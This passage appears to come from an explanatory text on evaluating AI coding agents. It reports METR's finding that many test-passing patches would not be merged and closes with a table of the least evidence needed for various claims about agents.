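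After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. METR also converted the results into time horizons, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were about 50 minutes based on the tests and eight minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These estimates are imprecise because the tasks covered a narrow range of lengths.

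The maintainers gave different kinds of reasons for rejecting patches. Some patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions, which are qualities the tests weren't designed to check. Others didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so the outcome check was wrong to pass them.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. They had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The models are no longer current, either. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a later benchmark that scores patches by whether maintainers would merge them. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on its hardest tasks, at 13.4%. That score covers only the hardest tasks, so it isn't comparable with METR's figures, but it shows that passing a maintainer's review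 was still difficult for a much newer model.

An outcome check can also miss a fragile method. Suppose an agent fills in a web form by clicking at fixed positions on the screen. It passes until someone moves a button. An evaluator could discover this by reading the trajectory, or by changing the layout and checking the outcome again. Changing the layout tests the weakness more directly, but the evaluator has to think of doing so.

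### The least evidence for each claim

The table lists the minimum evidence for several kinds of claim. A decision with serious consequences may need more.

| Claim | Example | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The result is correct | The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false | A sound check of the result, and a reading of exactly what it checks |
| The task is complete | The leap-year bug is gone | Tests that cover the behaviour in question |
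| The work is good enough to adopt | A project should merge this patch | An outcome check and a review of the work by someone who knows the required standard |
| The agent has the capability | It can diagnose unfamiliar faults | Repeated passes on fresh tasks with a low false-pass rate, or process evidence that the passes used the capability |
| The agent will succeed in use | It can answer this company's support requests | Outcomes on a representative sample of that work, with the same access and rules |
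| The agent lacks the capability | It can't break into this network | Repeated failures on sound tasks, with strong effort and a review of why it failed |
| The agent avoids harmful steps | It doesn't delete other people's files | Records of its actions and their side effects, including in failed runs |
| The agent deserves the credit | The model found the proof itself | A record of human guidance and of the earlier work it used |
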